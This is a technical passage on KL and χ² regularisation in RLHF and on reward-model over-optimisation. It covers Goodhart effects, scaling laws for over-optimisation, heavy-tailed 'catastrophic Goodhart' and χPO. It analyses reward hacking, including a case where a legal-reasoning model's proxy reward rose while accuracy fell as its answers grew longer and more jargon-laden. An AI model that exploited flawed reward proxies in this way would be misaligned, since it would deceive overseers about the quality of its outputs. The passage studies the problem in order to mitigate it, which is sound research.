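Resetting the reference also guarantees that raw reward is no lower at the end of a period between resets than at the start, provided reward minus penalty does not fall over that period. This holds for any penalty that is zero at the reference and never negative, including KL(π_ref‖π). But J_β against the original model can fall, as with any moving reference. In the right-or-wrong example with β = 0.1, one period with the whole-response k3 penalty leaves 9% of answers wrong, and a second period after a reset leaves 0.8%. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the resets with a moving-average reference.

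In Shah and colleagues' runs on fresh samples, a weaker penalty gave higher accuracy. But when they trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, using samples from older weights, training was unstable without a penalty. Setting β = 0.005 stabilised it, with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. They cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. These results favour keeping some penalty when samples are stale, but they do not show that the reference has to be the original model.

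In theory, the penalty helps preserve diversity. At the optimum of J_β, and at the optimum for k3 with whole responses, two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective prevents the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described.

A KL penalty may not preserve as much variety as a developer wants. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked models to recommend a city to visit, and the one trained with GRPO tended to name the same city. A model trained with their method, which adds a separate reward for groups of responses with different meanings, named a wider range of cities. The comparison varied this reward and not the KL penalty, so it does not measure how much variety the penalty preserved.

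Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, instead vary the strength of the penalty between prompts. They reward the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and prove that the best policy is the ordinary one with β replaced by β/(k(1−p)^(k−1)), where p is the optimal success rate on that prompt. For β = 0.5 and k = 4, solving their equation gives:

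| Reference success rate | Best success rate, one attempt | Best success rate, four attempts | Equivalent β for four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 45% | 40% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 88% | 61% | 2.2 |

The penalty becomes stronger on prompts the model already solves and weaker on those it rarely solves. The reference stays fixed, so the improvement proofs for J_β still apply to each prompt at its own β.

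## Reward-model over-optimisation: when the measured reward rises and quality falls

An improvement theorem applies only to the reward that the algorithm optimises. In RLHF that reward is usually a learned proxy, so a proof that J_β cannot fall does not guarantee that the responses get better. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

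### Proxy reward and true quality

Let r(y) be a response's proxy score, g(y) its true quality and e(y) = r(y) − g(y) the proxy's error. Averaged over the responses that a policy writes,

change in true quality = change in proxy reward − change in average error

The regularised objective splits in the same way because, as Tang and colleagues point out, its true and proxy versions subtract the same KL penalty, which cancels in the difference. The improvement proofs apply to the change in proxy reward, or in J_β, but not to the change in error.

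*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Their reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the proxy scores the first two correctly but gives the rare third response 1.2. The table shows three exact rounds of reweighting the previous policy with β = 0.3. The last column scores each policy by the proxy version of J_β, with β = 0.1 and the original reference:

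| Round | Probability of the overrated response | Proxy reward | Average error | True quality | J_β at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.743 | 0.759 |
| One | 0.08 | 0.848 | 0.060 | 0.788 | 0.833 |
| Two | 0.21 | 0.935 | 0.168 | 0.767 | 0.876 |
| Three | 0.44 | 1.024 | 0.351 | 0.673 | 0.891 |

Proxy reward and J_β both rise in every round. But in the second round the error grows by 0.108 and the proxy reward by only 0.087, so true quality falls. The third policy, which is the exact optimum for β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, is worse than the model it started from.

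This proxy would look good in a test on the reference policy's responses, where its correlation with true quality is 0.75. Under exponential reweighting, true quality rises as long as the covariance of r and g is positive under the current policy. In the example, that covariance turns negative between the first and second rounds.

An imperfect proxy does not always cause quality to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

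### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model in place of people, whose judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, then optimised against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-N sampling. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

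best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a larger b makes the decline start sooner. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size and b was smaller for larger proxies, so a larger proxy allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

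Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats by the usual formula for KL), and its predictions then held up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

More labels helped, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

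Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, for example, and keep doing so after the extra length has stopped helping. They also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Random noise alone does not explain the decline. If the error were normal and independent of a normally distributed true quality, a higher proxy score would always mean higher expected quality, only by less than the proxy suggests.

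### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs because it had not helped in the runs where they varied it. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so the resulting increase in J_β was entirely error. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

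Later work mostly treats the penalty as crude. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, which limits how far a wrong proxy can lead the policy but does not correct the proxy.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient. They argue that a proxy's errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged a smaller model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. The new penalty prevented this collapse and also outperformed a KL penalty across their other experiments. However,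 their theory assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and it does not rule out convergence to a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

A small logged KL is also weak evidence that quality has held up. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a legal-reasoning model in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was only 0.007 at step 45. If the KL readings covered whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the fall in sampled accuracy to about eight points, less than the observed fall, so they are probably per-token averages, which add up over a long answer. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

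### Later tests of the curve

The curve also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-like methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fits about as well, so these results are not evidence that the logarithmic form is better than a quadratic in d.

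Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, explains part of the shape. Suppose that rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Since J_β cannot exceed β log Z, the gain in reward over the reference is at most β KL + σ²/(2β) for every β. The best choice of β gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 KL)

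This matches the square-root growth that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, although it is only an upper bound. It applies to any reward with such tails, including true quality, and no algorithm can exceed it. Mroueh also shows that true reward rises less when the proxy overestimates it.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows like

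√(min(log M, K))

This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak for that proxy. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted noiseless data significantly better.

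Either way, returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. If the KL budget should grow like log M, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to it.

Their theory predicts that the true reward plateaus rather than declines. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy score equals the expected true reward however hard the policy optimises. Real proxies lack this property. The experiments used best-of-N and exponential reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs testing with human preferences and trained policies.

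Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new proxy. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by b d log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slowed over-optimisation in practice, with diminishing gains. Retraining also changes the reward model between rounds, so the proofs of improvement within one round no longer combine into a proof of improvement across rounds.

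### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some kinds of error no KL penalty is enough. Take a set of responses with total probability δ under the reference, and raise their probability to p without changing their relative odds. When p is small but much larger than δ, this costs about

p log(p/δ)

in KL. If each response in the set has an error of at least t, the average proxy reward rises by about pt or more. The gain per nat is therefore about t/log(p/δ), which grows without limit if errors grow faster than log(1/δ) as responses get rarer. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

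Compare two distributions of error. In the first, a fraction 1/t³ of the reference's responses have an error above t, and in the second the fraction is exp(−t). Each row of the table raises the average proxy reward by 10 or more:

| Error threshold t | New probability p | KL with the 1/t³ tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

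With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 units of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. It produces the same responses as before 99.999% of the time, so if true quality lies between 0 and 1, average quality can change by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

In this case J_β has no maximum for any β, because Z, the reference's average of exp(r/β), is infinite. J_β could then improve monotonically forever without the responses getting better. A bounded reward prevents this problem. A model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its Z is finite, but a proxy with very large errors on very rare responses would behave in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues stress that these low-KL policies are only one way to score highly, so the outcome depends on training.

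### Light tails and real reward models

KL regularisation works well when the error e has light tails and is independent of true quality g. The weight exp(r/β) is the product of exp(g/β) and exp(e/β), so with e independent of g, reweighting changes the distribution of quality exactly as a perfect reward would at the same β. The error increases the KL divergence but does not reduce quality, which keeps rising as β falls.

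Kwa and colleagues state a version of this result in which quality grows without bound as β approaches zero, but they assume that conclusion in the last step of their proof. The product argument fills this gap if Z is finite for every β. An exponential tail does not meet this condition because Z becomes infinite when β is small enough.

Independence between error and quality matters as much as light tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4, but only where quality is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high proxy scores then finds responses with large errors and ordinary quality. Average quality levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.

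Tests of two open reward models suggest that their scores have light-tailed distributions. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was less clear. Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

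These tests measure the whole reward rather than its error, and a sample of 16,000 provides little information about rarer responses, which a trained policy may well produce. If the tails are light, the decline Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from dependence between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, though they cannot exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's models.

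### Carrying reward error over to a new policy

Tang and colleagues bound the damage with the χ² divergence, the average under the reference of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)². If the developer trains the reward model on the reference's responses to the same prompts,

|average error under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(average of e² under π_ref)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the three-response example, the bounds for the three rounds are 0.131, 0.203 and 0.361, and the actual errors are 0.060, 0.168 and 0.351. If the prompts also differ, a second factor of the same kind multiplies the bound.

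Applying the same inequality to the change in error gives a condition for real improvement over the reference:

gain in true quality ≥ gain in proxy reward − √χ² × s

where s is the standard deviation of e under the reference. A constant error drops out. In the example s is 0.112, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.023 after the first round and 0.009 after the second, but nothing after the third. A developer would find this hard to use, because, as Tang and colleagues note, preference labels do not usually reveal the size of the error.

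KL cannot replace χ² in these bounds. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the policy with a KL of 0.0003 has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

### Adding a χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a χ² term to the objective:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (β/2) χ²(π‖π_ref)

If z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), then at the optimum r(y) equals β(z + log z) plus a constant for each prompt, where the KL objective alone would give β log z. χPO makes this replacement in the DPO loss and clips the result to a fixed range. The KL term is still necessary because it keeps every probability positive, and the formula for r(y) holds only under that condition.

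The new term penalises large increases in probability heavily. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL optimum can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the limit for χPO's optimum is of order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 for KL and 11 for χPO. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the combined penalty gives the overrated response a probability of 0.07, compared with 0.44 under KL alone. True quality is then 0.820, while KL alone reaches at most 0.790 for any β.

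The main theorem covers true reward directly. It assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference wrote the n labelled pairs, and that the network can represent the optimum. Leaving out constants, with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy falls short of a comparison policy π_c by at most

V exp(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n), where C is the average of π_c(y)/π_ref(y) under π_c

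Here |Π| is the number of policies in the allowed class, and V bounds the differences between the rewards they imply. The coverage coefficient C equals 1 + χ²(π_c‖π_ref), so the data need to cover only π_c, the policy the developer wants to match, whereas DPO's guarantees require good coverage of every policy in the class. In one constructed case, even with the best β, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n.

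The reference model has C = 1, so with enough data χPO cannot end up much worse than it. The amount of data needed may be large, since exp(2R) is already about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer does not know. Choosing β without them still gives a guarantee, but with C in place of √C.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs, with standard errors of at most 3.9 points:

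| Method | β | One pass through the data | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 0.05 | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| χPO | 0.005 | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The methods are practically equal at their best settings. χPO degrades much less with a low β or extra training, although it still lost 8.5 points after four passes at β = 0.05. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger total penalty, because χPO adds the χ² term at the same β.

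The theorem assumes that the labellers' preferences are correct. In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments, the labellers preferred summaries that mostly copied the source, so χPO trained on unlimited data from them would still learn to copy.
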